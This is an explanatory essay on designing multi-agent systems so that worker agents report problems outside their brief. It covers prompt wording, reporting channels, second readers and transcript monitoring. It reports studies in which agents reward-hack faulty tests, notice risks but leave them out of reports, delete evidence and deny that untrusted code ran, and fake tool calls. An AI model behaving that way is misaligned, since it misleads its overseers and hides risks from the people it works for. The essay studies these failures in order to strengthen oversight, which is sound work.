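| Signs | Odds of an intruder | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |

Suppose the brief tells workers to mention a problem only if there is at least a 10% chance that it is real. Each worker has seen one sign of an intruder, estimates the chance at 5% and leaves it out. The orchestrator gets three reports with nothing unusual in them, although the three signs together make an intruder more likely than not. Better reasoning by the workers would not help, because 5% is the right estimate for one sign.

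The orchestrator may even become more confident that there is no intruder. If each sign appears in 50% of projects with an intruder and 10% of those without, a worker that looks and finds no sign provides some evidence against an intruder, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An orchestrator that mistakes three reports that don't mention a sign for three searches that found none would lower its estimated probability of an intruder from 1% to about 0.2%.

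Engineers have studied the same problem in networks of sensors that can send only short messages to a central station. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, explains that the messages that best help the station decide may be very poor if read as the sensors' own verdicts. Similarly, if a worker mentions a possible intruder whenever the chance is 5%, there will be no intruder 19 times out of 20, but mentioning it may still be the right message to send the orchestrator.

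A lower threshold would let the three signs through but also cause more false alarms. Fukui saw a similar tradeoff across five successive versions of Claude, which missed fewer contradictions when the work was split but raised more false alarms on documents without contradictions.

Pooling evidence can catch more than single alerts for the same number of false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test on security logs in which three faint anomalies concerned the same person or service, a few hours apart. One method added up the evidence for each person or service and gave rare events more weight. With at most ten false alarms a day, it caught 37% of these cases, while rules that matched known signs of attack caught none.

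Multiplying is valid only if the signs are independent, both when there is an intruder and when there isn't. Suppose a colleague updated the website from a hotel in another time zone and restarted the server. That would explain the changed file, the unfamiliar address and the missing hour. If a single innocent event often produces all three signs, together they are only slightly stronger evidence of an intruder than one sign alone, and the probability stays close to 5%.

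### What the orchestrator has to collect

To reach 56%, the orchestrator needs the workers' observations, not just their verdicts. Tsitsiklis shows that likelihood ratios would be enough in theory, but each ratio refers to a particular hypothesis, and nobody has told the workers to consider an intruder. The orchestrator may not think of one either until it reads the second sign. A plain description, such as "this file changed at 3 a.m. and no author is recorded", is still useful when someone forms the hypothesis later.

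Each description has to include the time of the observation and what it concerns, so that the orchestrator can match it with others. For example, three messages that read "puddle by the power strip" don't show that the puddle is growing, but if they also include the time and the puddle's rough width, the orchestrator can see that it has doubled.

The source matters because several workers may be reporting the same evidence. If all three learned of the missing hour from the same log, the orchestrator has only one warning sign and should stay at 5%. It can spot the duplicates if each observation comes with its file and line.

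The orchestrator also needs to know which workers looked and found nothing. Suppose ten workers each check for a sign, with the same 50% and 10% rates as before. If three find one and seven don't, the probability of an intruder is only about 2%, even though three signs from three workers justified an alarm. If four find one, the probability is about 16%. Each worker should report what it checked, so that a worker that never opened the relevant files isn't counted among the seven.

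All this detail could fill the orchestrator's context, which dividing the work was meant to prevent. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in the records of other agents' work. To save context, its workers return short summaries and write their full evidence to a file that the orchestrator can read if needed. The system also instructs the orchestrator in its prompt not to drop a hypothesis just because only a few cases support it. On the schedule project, workers could add one line per oddity to a shared file, with the time, the source and the part of the website it concerns.

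Some agent still has to read that file and look for connections. Models did this well in HiddenBench when they had all the facts, and in Periphery-Bench when they had the three images in order. But the evacuation task has only eleven facts, and nearly all of them bear on the decision. A model may do much worse with a file of a thousand oddities in which three are related.

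## How to word a request for surprises

A shared file of oddities is useful only if workers write in it. The second version of the schedule brief told the worker that it "may mention unrelated problems", and a worker can comply with that without mentioning any. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the general guide to Claude's current models, recommends asking explicitly for anything beyond what the task strictly requires.

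A worker that is explicitly asked for surprises may still write "nothing unusual" as a formality, or invent a surprise because it was asked for one. Wording that discourages one of these failures often encourages the other.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

Doctors have a similar problem with patients who don't mention everything that worries them. Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary-care visit, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but an opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" often gets them to mention only one.

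*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson, Elliott and colleagues, 2007) tested two follow-up questions with 20 family doctors. One asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss, and the other whether there was "anything else". Among patients who had listed more than one concern in a survey before the visit, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything".

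In the comparison group, where doctors seldom asked about further concerns, 37% of these patients left with a nontrivial concern unmet. Asking about "something else" eliminated more than three-quarters of such cases, while asking about "anything else" made little difference. Neither question made visits longer.

The usual explanation is that "any" leans towards the answer no and "some" towards yes. That doesn't justify asking a worker "What else is wrong with these files?" The patients had already written down a second concern, so yes was the true answer for them. A worker that has read two folders with nothing wrong in them has no second concern, and it may make one up if the question assumes there is one. The study also can't show whether models respond to the two words as patients do, but a tester could find out by trying both words on the planted and clean copies of the project.

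*How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns* (Robinson and Heritage, 2016), a study of 144 videotaped visits, found that questions about further concerns can also bias patients against raising problems that a doctor has already diagnosed. Words such as "new", "unexpected" and "surprising" might have the same effect on a worker. If a comment beside the password reads "move this before launch", the worker may decide that the password isn't a surprise because someone evidently knows about it. The orchestrator can prevent this by asking for problems "including any that someone seems to know about already".

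### An open invitation or named categories

An open invitation, such as "tell me about other problems you come across", can catch problems nobody predicted. It fails when the worker doesn't recognize something as a problem or guesses the orchestrator wouldn't care. A list of categories, such as exposed passwords, personal data and wrong dates, removes that guesswork for everything on the list.

Researchers who run drug trials have compared checklists with open questions as ways to ask about side effects. Bent, Padula and Avins (2006), in *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events*, questioned 214 men who had unknowingly taken a placebo for a month. About three-quarters of the men given a checklist of common side effects reported at least one, compared with about one in seven of those asked an open question.

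No drug caused any of these symptoms, though many were presumably real, since people get headaches anyway. The checklist was much better at collecting symptoms, but it did not help separate the ones that mattered from the rest. Similarly, a worker given a list of ten categories could find something to put under most of them.

A list also directs attention away from whatever is not on it. Students in Yanai and Lercher's study did worse when given specific hypotheses, even though they also had the open question, so adding "and anything else" to a list may not restore that attention. Anthropic's code-review service avoids part of this problem by giving each reviewing agent one class of issue and filtering the results in a separate step, but an orchestrator with a single worker on the schedule doesn't have that option.

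A request for surprises can describe consequences. "Anything that could harm the site, its users or its data" covers an exposed password and a page of student grades, as well as problems the orchestrator hasn't thought of, while leaving out spelling mistakes. However, the worker has to judge what could cause harm, and it may not know enough about the project to do so.

### Asking at the start or at the end

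A request for surprises at the start can change what the worker pays attention to and what it writes down as it works. It might also distract the worker from the schedule. A question asked after the report can't affect the answer, but the worker can reply only from what it has read and still has in its context.

The robot experiments allow a rough comparison between asking early and asking late. When Rahman and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol only at the end whether it had noticed anything unusual or repeated, it described 18% of the real patterns. When they asked at the start for any pattern, its handoff note covered 33%, and the question at the end raised this to 51%. The other three agents also reported more real patterns with the early request than with the late question, but they invented more patterns too.

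On long jobs, a worker may follow the early request while it works and then leave what it found out of its report. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes final messages that cover only the last step of a task. If the worker found the password in the second minute and the cause of the stale schedule in the eleventh, such a message would include only the cause. The orchestrator can ask the worker to list each problem when it sees it and to copy the list into the report.

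### An optional remark or a required entry

If mentioning other problems is optional, the orchestrator can't tell whether a worker that mentions none found nothing or forgot the request. A required entry, even if it is just "none", at least shows that the worker answered the question. Anthropic's code-review service, for example, always includes in its results a count of bugs that predate the change under review, even when the count is zero.

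The entry becomes boilerplate if workers write "none" whatever they have read. Suppose one project in 20 has a serious problem outside the question the worker was asked, and the worker writes "none" for 90% of the clean projects. If it also writes "none" for 85% of the projects with a problem, a "none" lowers the probability of a problem only from 5% to 4.7%. If it writes "none" for 20% of those projects, the probability falls to about 1.2%. A tester can measure both rates by giving workers copies of a project with and without a planted problem.

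Asking the worker to list what it read makes a report of no surprises more informative. If the worker writes "None; I read the build file and the two schedule files," the orchestrator learns that the worker never opened the configuration file. The list could be wrong, but the orchestrator can check it against the transcript.

Examples in the brief also matter. Anthropic recommends varied examples, so that the model doesn't pick up a pattern the author didn't intend. If the only sample report in a worker's standing instructions ends with "Other problems: none", many real reports may end that way too. A second sample that lists a problem would help, preferably a problem that doesn't resemble what the orchestrator most hopes to find.

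A required entry also pressures the worker to fill it, so the brief should make clear that "none" is acceptable. It will often be the right answer. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reviewers assigned only to find bugs report something in only 31% of changes under 50 lines.

Requiring evidence may also discourage workers from making up problems. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes an instruction to check every claim about progress against a tool result before reporting it. In the company's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports. Those tests covered the agent's own work, not surprises, but a similar rule could require a file and line number for each problem. A worker that reports a password in a file, for example, should only have to show that the text is there, not that the password still works.

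### A threshold or "report everything"

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model told to "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick" in a code-review prompt may investigate just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but not report those it judges to be below the threshold. A team that changes models can therefore receive fewer bug reports from a model that is better at finding bugs. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning. Anthropic's general guide, which also covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, omits the warning and recommends testing advice about one model before applying it to another.

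Anthropic's remedy is to ask the reviewer for every issue, including minor and uncertain ones, with its confidence and the estimated severity, and to filter the issues in a later step. If the reviewer must filter its own findings, Anthropic advises replacing words like "important" with a concrete rule. In the guide's example, the reviewer reports any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result, and leaves out only matters of style or naming.

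Anthropic gives no figures for how many bugs a threshold hides. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found that Opus 4.8 reported fewer critical findings than the company's usual combination of models (29 against 35) and fewer major ones (81 against 119). CodeRabbit's working explanation is that Opus 4.8 takes conservative prompts literally. But Opus 4.8 also reported roughly twice as many minor findings and nitpicks, and a model obeying an instruction to report only serious issues should have reported fewer. The explanation may be right about some prompts, but these numbers don't support it well.

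"Report everything" works in code review partly because the reviewer is looking only for bugs. A worker that reads two folders to fix a schedule could report hundreds of oddities, from an unused image to an old copyright date. The orchestrator should instead ask for everything within a limited subject, such as problems that could harm the site, its users or its data. It should also ask separately how likely each problem is to be real and how serious it would be, so that the worker still reports unlikely but serious ones.

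Someone also has to sort the results. In tests of its own code reviewer, OpenAI found that a small budget was enough to catch a large share of the serious bugs people had already identified, and that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. This favors a small-budget search followed by a more careful check. However, a request for surprises is meant to produce new findings, and a test built on known bugs can't show whether those are correct.

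### Telling the worker the larger goal

A worker can apply any of these instructions better if it knows what the job is for. Anthropic suggests first stating the larger task, who it is for and why they need the result, and then making the request, so that the model can connect the task to relevant information instead of guessing the intent.

To keep reports short, the same Anthropic guide suggests telling the model to "drop details that don't change what the reader would do next". The worker then has to judge each detail by what it believes the reader plans to do. If it knows that the files will go public on Friday, it should report the password, because the reader would want to remove it first. But if it thinks the reader only wants to repair a schedule, the same instruction is a reason to leave the password out.

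Such a worker should report what the US Army calls "exceptional information." Commanders list in advance the information they need for their decisions, and exceptional information is whatever they would have listed if they had foreseen the need for it. Subordinates have to recognize it without being asked, so Army doctrine relies on their knowing what the commander is trying to achieve. This is a rule for soldiers, not an experimental result, but it is easy to adapt for a brief: "Tell me what I would have asked about if I had known it was there."

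That sentence helps little if the worker knows nothing about the orchestrator's plans. A stated goal can also narrow the worker's attention, so the brief should say that problems unrelated to the goal are worth reporting too.

For narrow tasks, Anthropic suggests that a model which thinks a request is mistaken should "say so in a sentence and continue with the task as asked". That advice would suit a worker that receives a brief about a film and finds a novel. It doesn't cover the password, because the request to fix the schedule isn't mistaken.

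### Encouragement and threats

Some people try to make agents more thorough by changing the tone of their instructions. WUJI (2026), in *Trust Over Fear*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 on nine debugging and review jobs, all based on real bugs in a program of about 3,000 lines. The agent received either the task alone or the task with a long prompt that expressed trust in its judgment, set out a debugging method and told it to verify assumptions and take initiative.

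With the trust prompt, the agent reported 51 problems that the task had not mentioned, and without it, 32. Three of the jobs were open-ended reviews, in which finding more problems was the assignment. In the six debugging jobs, which are closer to a worker's narrow brief, the number rose from 20 to 30.

WUJI then repeated all nine jobs five times and added a prompt that threatened the agent with replacement. Runs averaged 38.6 unrequested problems with the task alone, 42.4 with threats and 48.2 with trust. The gain from trust over the task alone is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but the difference between trust and threats could be (p = 0.249). The evidence for the title's claim is therefore weak on unrequested bugs.

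The study used one model and one program. WUJI wrote the trust prompt, designed the jobs and decided which problems counted as unrequested, and no independent reviewer checked whether the additional problems were real or serious. The first experiment's figures also contain mistakes. The trust condition's total is given as 33 problems, which is fewer than the 51 unrequested problems it should include. The paper states that the trust prompt did better in every job, but its table shows a tie in one. The paper also describes its test as two-tailed, but the reported p-value of 0.002 counts only chance results that favor the trust prompt. Accounting for the tie and counting results in both directions raises the p-value to about 0.008.

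These mistakes don't erase the effect, but its cause is unclear. The trust prompt combined a friendly tone with a method and an instruction to take initiative, and the instruction alone might have produced the effect. Someone with room for 70 more words in a brief would probably do better to use them to explain what to report than to add praise or threats.

### Three wordings for the schedule brief

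This request belongs at the end of the third version of the schedule brief, in place of the sentence that begins "You may mention unrelated problems":

> After the fix, add an entry called "Other problems". Note problems as you work. Include anything I would have asked about if I had known it was there, even if someone seems to know about it already. For each problem, give the file and line and say what could go wrong. You do not need to prove that it will. Do not copy passwords or personal data into the report. The five-sentence limit does not apply to this entry. If you have nothing to add, "none" is a perfectly good answer, but list the files you read.

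| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| An entry called "Other problems" | The orchestrator can tell an empty answer from a forgotten one |
| Note them as you work | An early find survives until the report |
| Whatever I would have asked about | The worker judges by Friday's plan, not by the question about the PDF |
| Even if someone seems to know | A warning comment beside the password doesn't excuse leaving it out |
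| File and line, but no proof | Inventions become harder and suspicions remain allowed |
| Do not copy passwords | The report doesn't become a second place where the password is exposed |
| No sentence limit | The answer and the warning don't compete for space |
| "None" and the files read | The worker has less reason to invent, and the orchestrator can see what it didn't open |

If another agent will sort the results, the worker can report more and judge less:

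> Each time you see something in these files that could harm the site, its users or its data, add a line to oddities.txt, the only file you may edit. Include things that are probably harmless, because another agent will sort them. Give the time, the file and line, what you saw, how likely it is to be a real problem and how bad it would be if it were. Leave out spelling, style and layout. Do not open files you don't need for the schedule.

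The permission to edit one file is necessary because the schedule brief forbids all edits. Mentioning another agent lets the worker know that it doesn't have to protect the reader from trivia. With separate estimates of likelihood and harm, that agent can keep a report of a password that is probably a dummy, and it can use the time and location to match this worker's oddities with those of others. The last sentence keeps the search for oddities from taking over the job, but it also means the worker will miss problems in files it doesn't open.

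An orchestrator that has already received a report without any such request can still resume the worker and ask:

> I have your answer about the schedule, and it does not need to change. On Friday we will publish all the files in these folders. Go back over the text you have already read, without opening new files. Which lines, if any, should we deal with before strangers can see them? Give the file and line number for each, without copying any secrets.

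The opening keeps the worker from treating the question as a complaint and revising a correct answer. Directing the worker to the text makes it less likely to reply from its own summary of the job, which probably doesn't mention the password. By writing "Which lines, if any", the orchestrator asks for particular places without assuming they exist.

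## Separate reporting channels and second readers

A request for surprises works only if the worker adds something to its report and the orchestrator acts on it. Some remedies don't depend on that remark, and the best choice depends on why the password went missing:

| What went wrong | Remedy that can help |
|---|---|
| The worker never registered the password | A second reader with the same files and an open question |
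| The worker took it for a dummy | A second reader that knows the files will go public on Friday |
| The worker saw the danger but left it out | A reporting channel |
| The orchestrator dropped the warning | A reporting channel that leads to a person |

Stored records can help in all four cases, but only if someone opens them.

### What agents report when they have a tool for it

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents would do less reward hacking (passing a test without solving the problem behind it) if they could report a faulty test instead. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected correct answers. The agents did less reward hacking when they could report the fault.

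An agent could always use its submitted answer to mention the fault, and in some runs it also had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer. A language model searched the agents' visible reasoning and code comments for concerns about the tests and found them in 44.3% of 1,800 runs. Only 11.8% of the submitted answers raised a concern, so agents often noticed a problem but left it out of their answers.

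Agents used the reporting tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone, and in 26.4% when they also had a written policy against cheating on the tests. Of their 154 reports, 153 named the real fault. Agents with the tool solved about as many problems as those without it, so reporting does not seem to have distracted them from the job.

Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of being urged to use it. In both sets of runs, the prompt also described reporting as "a normal and expected part of responsible operation" and told agents to prefer it to submitting a solution they knew was wrong. With the policy, the prompt added that an agent facing a conflict "must escalate rather than proceed".

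Agents had the tool only on problems that contained a fault, so the near-perfect accuracy can't show how often they would have complained about sound tests.

A faulty test also interferes with the assigned job, whereas an exposed password doesn't. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, studied a problem more like the password. They gave 15 models a simple data task in a folder that also held an untrusted file, whose code could run unnoticed without disrupting the task. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 74% of those trials, the agent's record showed some awareness of the risk, but only 21% of the final reports mentioned the risk. The agents had no separate reporting channel, so it is unclear how many would have used one.

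### Designing a channel for the schedule project

For the schedule project, workers' messages should go directly to the site's owner, because the orchestrator could drop them. The publishing program could stay locked while any message is unresolved, so that a warning still prevents publication if the owner doesn't read it before Friday.

Gomez's tool would need different wording here. It was described as a tool for agents that could not produce a correct solution, but a worker that has repaired the schedule has produced one. After a report, the tool returned a message that no further attempts were needed. That message makes sense when a faulty test blocks the job, but a worker that reports a password should still finish the schedule.

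The tool's four fields are worth copying in part. They covered the type of problem, an assessment, what the agent had tried and what the reviewer should do. In one report, Claude Fable 5 explained that a test accepted only one of many valid answers. It noted that the stored answer included the contest date, which no program could have calculated, and proposed a test that would accept any valid answer. A person could act on that report without reading the agent's history.

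*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* describes an experiment in which adding a bare mention of an event to a report did not help readers answer questions about it. Adding evidence raised their scores by 19 percentage points compared with the bare mention. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the right answers, so an agent writing its own report would probably raise scores by less.

A tool description for the schedule project could read:

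> Use this tool to tell the site's owner about anything in these files that could cause harm once strangers can read them, whether or not it affects your task. You do not need to be sure. A false alarm takes about a minute of the owner's time, but a missed password could expose the whole database. Give the file and line, what you saw, what could go wrong and anything you checked. Do not copy passwords or personal data. Sending a message does not end your task, so carry on with the schedule afterwards.

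The sentence about a false alarm gives the worker a reason to report a password that is probably a dummy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models made nearly optimal decisions about when to hand over to a person if they reasoned at length and the prompt spelled out the downsides of each choice. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions, which are simpler than judging a configuration file.

The same paper found that models varied widely in how readily they handed over a decision, and that size did not predict this. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points. The models Gomez tested with both the tool and the policy also varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in 53% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 47%, Kimi K2.7 Code in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to report, unless someone has tested the channel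 with the model that will use it.

Gomez also warns that agents working together could misuse a reporting channel by filing false reports or impersonating one another. The evaluator METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. The software that runs the workers, rather than the agents, should therefore add the sender and time to each message and copy in the relevant line from the file, with any secret blacked out.

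### Why a second reader needs the files

A separate reporting channel can't help with a password that the worker never noticed. A second reader might find the password, but not from the worker's report, because nothing in it points to the configuration file. In Shin's experiment, the model that recovered all 24 omitted findings had the original text as well as the report.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the original material matters when one model checks another's answer. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources did not say. A model that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot.

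Across 1,100 claims, three models that saw only the claim scored between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source document, the same models scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive model did much worse without the document than the cheapest did with it, despite a list price 10 to 17 times as high. On a limited budget, giving a cheaper model the source document therefore makes more sense than paying for a better model without it.

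The main drawback of a second reader is that covering the same files again roughly doubles the reading. Kumar and colleagues found a method for checking claims that requires less reading. When they showed the model only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source.

That shortcut would miss the password. The sentences closest to a claim about the PDF's build instructions are in the build file, so the reader would never see the configuration file. A better way to save tokens might be to give the reader the files that the worker opened but did not cite, though this would still miss a password in a file that the worker never opened.

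Access to the source may also help less when the folder is very large. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on summaries of long documents, it raised the model's score only from 0.689 to 0.700. An orchestrator could divide the folder among several readers, but then none of them could see a warning that depends on files given to different readers.

### When the second reader misses the same things

A second reader given the same brief as the worker is likely to leave out the same things, so it needs an open-ended question instead. If it is the same model as the worker, it may also share the worker's weaknesses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model was also one of the reviewers.

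Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. The results also varied with which runs Song paired, from 45% to 57% of the errors for the mixed pairs and from 30% to 43% for the Opus 4.6 pairs.

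The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Opus 4.6 had missed 94 and GPT-5.4 had missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54:

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

The other 11 could come from shared blind spots, or just from some errors being harder for any reader to find.

It is unclear how much it helps to use a different developer's model as the second reader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges shared errors about as much across developers as within them. The first result comes largely from multiple-choice questions and the second from judging which of two answers is better. Neither task closely resembles searching a folder for problems.

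An orchestrator should therefore not treat agreement between two companies' models as two independent checks. A simple program that searches for text resembling passwords misses different things than a language model does. It would probably find this password, but it would miss an exam listed on the wrong day.

### Keeping records that someone can check

The orchestrator can't inspect evidence that nobody saved. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* compared how well a model could answer questions about 37 coding jobs from different records. The model scored 52.0% using only the agent's reports, 73.6% using everything displayed in the terminal, which was about four times as long as the reports, and 92.7% using the full record, including the agent's reasoning. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so resuming a worker to question it can be as informative as reading its whole history.

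But all these scores depend on someone asking the right question. In one job, an agent realized that changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error, but its progress reports did not explain this. When asked, a reader with the full record could say what would trigger the error, but someone relying on the reports would have had no reason to ask.

A team can avoid this by checking records routinely instead of waiting for a suspicious report. It could have a model search every worker's transcript for remarks such as "probably a test value", which would catch a worker that saw the password and dismissed it. In Gomez's runs with the reporting tool, a search of the agents' visible reasoning and comments identified the real fault 38.2% of the time. Adding the agents' reports raised the rate to 48.3%, so a reporting channel is useful even where someone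 already monitors the transcripts.

The stored record also has to be complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program that checks code for mistakes, then filtered the program's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms". Anyone judging that check would need the full output, including any warnings.

Workers can also remove evidence, with or without meaning to. Yang and colleagues found that in 10 of the 62 trials in which the untrusted code ran, the agent had deleted or overwritten the file showing that it had run. Three final reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which outside logs recorded it running 19 times. The orchestrator's software should therefore save logs where workers can't edit them. The same applies to the shared file of oddities, which a worker could accidentally overwrite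 while adding a line.

### Overlapping assignments and a worker without a question

An orchestrator can also give two workers the same files with different questions. Suppose, as in the earlier test, that a worker with a narrow brief reports 14 of 38 problems, or 37%. If a second worker left out problems independently of the first, the chance that at least one of them reported a given problem would be 60%:

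1 − (24/38)² ≈ 0.60

If both briefs say "return only the answer", the omissions won't be independent, and the true figure could be close to 37%. Overlap helps more when the questions lead workers to look for different things. The system in *Insights Generator* sends some workers to look for errors and others to look for steps an agent should have taken but didn't. On the schedule project, one worker could trace the build while another checked which files strangers could open. The second worker would have a reason to report the password as part of its answer.

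Some files may be irrelevant to every question the orchestrator thinks of, but one worker without an assigned question can cover those. The orchestrator still needs to tell it that the files will go public on Friday. The orchestrator can also give it a list of files that no other worker opened to read first, before it moves on to files that workers opened but never cited. If the schedule worker stopped before it reached the configuration file, that file would be on the list.

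## What unrequested reports cost and when they are worth it

Every remedy so far gives someone more to read, and much of it will turn out not to matter. The worker uses tokens to write the extra report, the report takes up space in the orchestrator's context, and a person may spend an afternoon investigating a password that was only a dummy.

### Tokens and reading time

Writing the report is its smallest drawback. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, so a 100-token note about a password adds very little. The proportion is larger on a tiny job. Anthropic's order-lookup worker writes such short reports that a 30-token line with "Other problems: none" and a list of the records it read would make each one 30% to 60% longer.

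What the orchestrator receives also stays in its context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session with four workers running at once. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and the tool it used copied one worker's whole transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same. Garg argues that a team pays for tokens once, but clutter in the orchestrator's context affects every later decision in the session.

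This was one session, and Garg had no measurements of the resources each step used. The orchestrator claimed that the transcripts used more resources than the workers' duplicated effort. A three-sentence note is hundreds of times shorter than those transcripts, so whether it does harm probably depends on its content.

### Which notes confuse an orchestrator

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small language models for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, such as random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens. When Liu instead filled the space with sentences of the same form as the hidden one, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

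The rival codes caused most of the drop in accuracy. In shorter texts, five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly when no other sentence gave a code for the river, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. When one of 50 distracting sentences matched the true sentence except for its number, accuracy fell from 100% to 67%. With two such sentences, it fell to 33%. Sentences about a "backup code" did not lower accuracy.

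These drops in accuracy look worse than they are, because when two sentences give different codes for the river and nothing shows which is correct, even a perfect reader will be right only half the time. An orchestrator faces the same problem when one worker reports that an exam is on June 3 and another reports June 5. Leaving out the second date would make the orchestrator more confident but no more likely to be right. To choose between the dates, it needs to know where each came from and how old the information is.

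A note about an exposed password doesn't compete with anything in a report about a schedule, so by Liu's results it should do almost no harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), however, cites evidence that a coherent statement about an unrelated subject can substantially lower accuracy. On a multiple-choice exam, Liu found that about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 59% to 36%, while neutral text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5%.

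Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, ran a test closer to an orchestrator's work, in which one model answered questions from several agents working on different jobs. With all the agents' material in its context, the model answered 60% of questions correctly with three agents and 21% with ten. The material from ten agents was only about 2,900 tokens by Patel's figures, so length can't explain the drop. The model often gave one agent an answer that belonged to another's job.

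Patel then gave the model full material only from the agent that was asking, plus a status note of at most 200 tokens on each of the others. Accuracy rose to 90–98% across eight scenarios. Most of the agents were scripts, and the gain was smaller with real agents, at 17 to 20 percentage points. Still, an orchestrator can apparently hold short notes about many other matters and do its main job well.

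A false note can do much more harm if the orchestrator believes it. In *DRNOISE* (2026), one misleading document lowered the accuracy of four otherwise strong research models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 also stopped sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

### Workers that lose track of the job

Rahman and colleagues' robots and Gomez's coding agents did their assigned work about as well when they were also asked to report problems. This is some evidence against the concern that a worker asked to report surprises might go looking for them and neglect the schedule.

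But those agents only had to report what they came across. A worker that opens extra files to look for oddities also reads more clutter, which can lower its performance. *DuMateBench* (2026) describes a test of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, in folders to which the researchers had added old versions, duplicated text and conflicting values. At the highest level of clutter, Claude Code's score fell by 18.5 percentage points, while the best of the five lost 1.7. Since the model was the same, the software around it must account for much of the difference.

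Web searches also return irrelevant material. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that such material harmed the final conclusions of 13.5% of the subtasks that a research system gave its search agent. None of these agents had to report surprises, so the figures show only the risk of reading more than a worker needs.

### How readers respond to too many alerts

Hospitals have had too many alerts for decades, and researchers have measured how clinicians respond. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed more than 1.2 million software reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, shown to 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted any given one fell by 30% in relative terms, for example from 27% to 19%. Repetition reduced acceptance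 further, and about a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Clinicians did not become less likely to accept a new reminder as it grew older, so the problem seems to be the number of alerts and their repetition more than boredom. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who receive many reminders may differ in other ways.

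The evidence on bedside monitor alarms is thinner than their reputation suggests. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that the share of alarms needing any action ranged from under 1% to 36% across studies. Only two studies tested whether nurses respond more slowly when they hear more alarms. Both found that they do, but one found no link with false alarms in particular.

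Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and the same extra load would add about 27 seconds. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". Staff there apparently keep responding to alarms they can recognize as serious and let the others wait.

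None of this shows that a model would start ignoring alerts after many false ones, and an orchestrator that starts each job afresh has no memory of last month's false alerts. But the site's owner remembers them, and may stop opening the messages after a dozen alerts about dummy passwords.

### Follow-up work

In medicine, an incidental finding is something a test reveals that is unrelated to the reason for the test. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked general physicians what such findings had led to. They invited 991 physicians and analyzed 376 replies, although the paper's summary gives the sample as 991.

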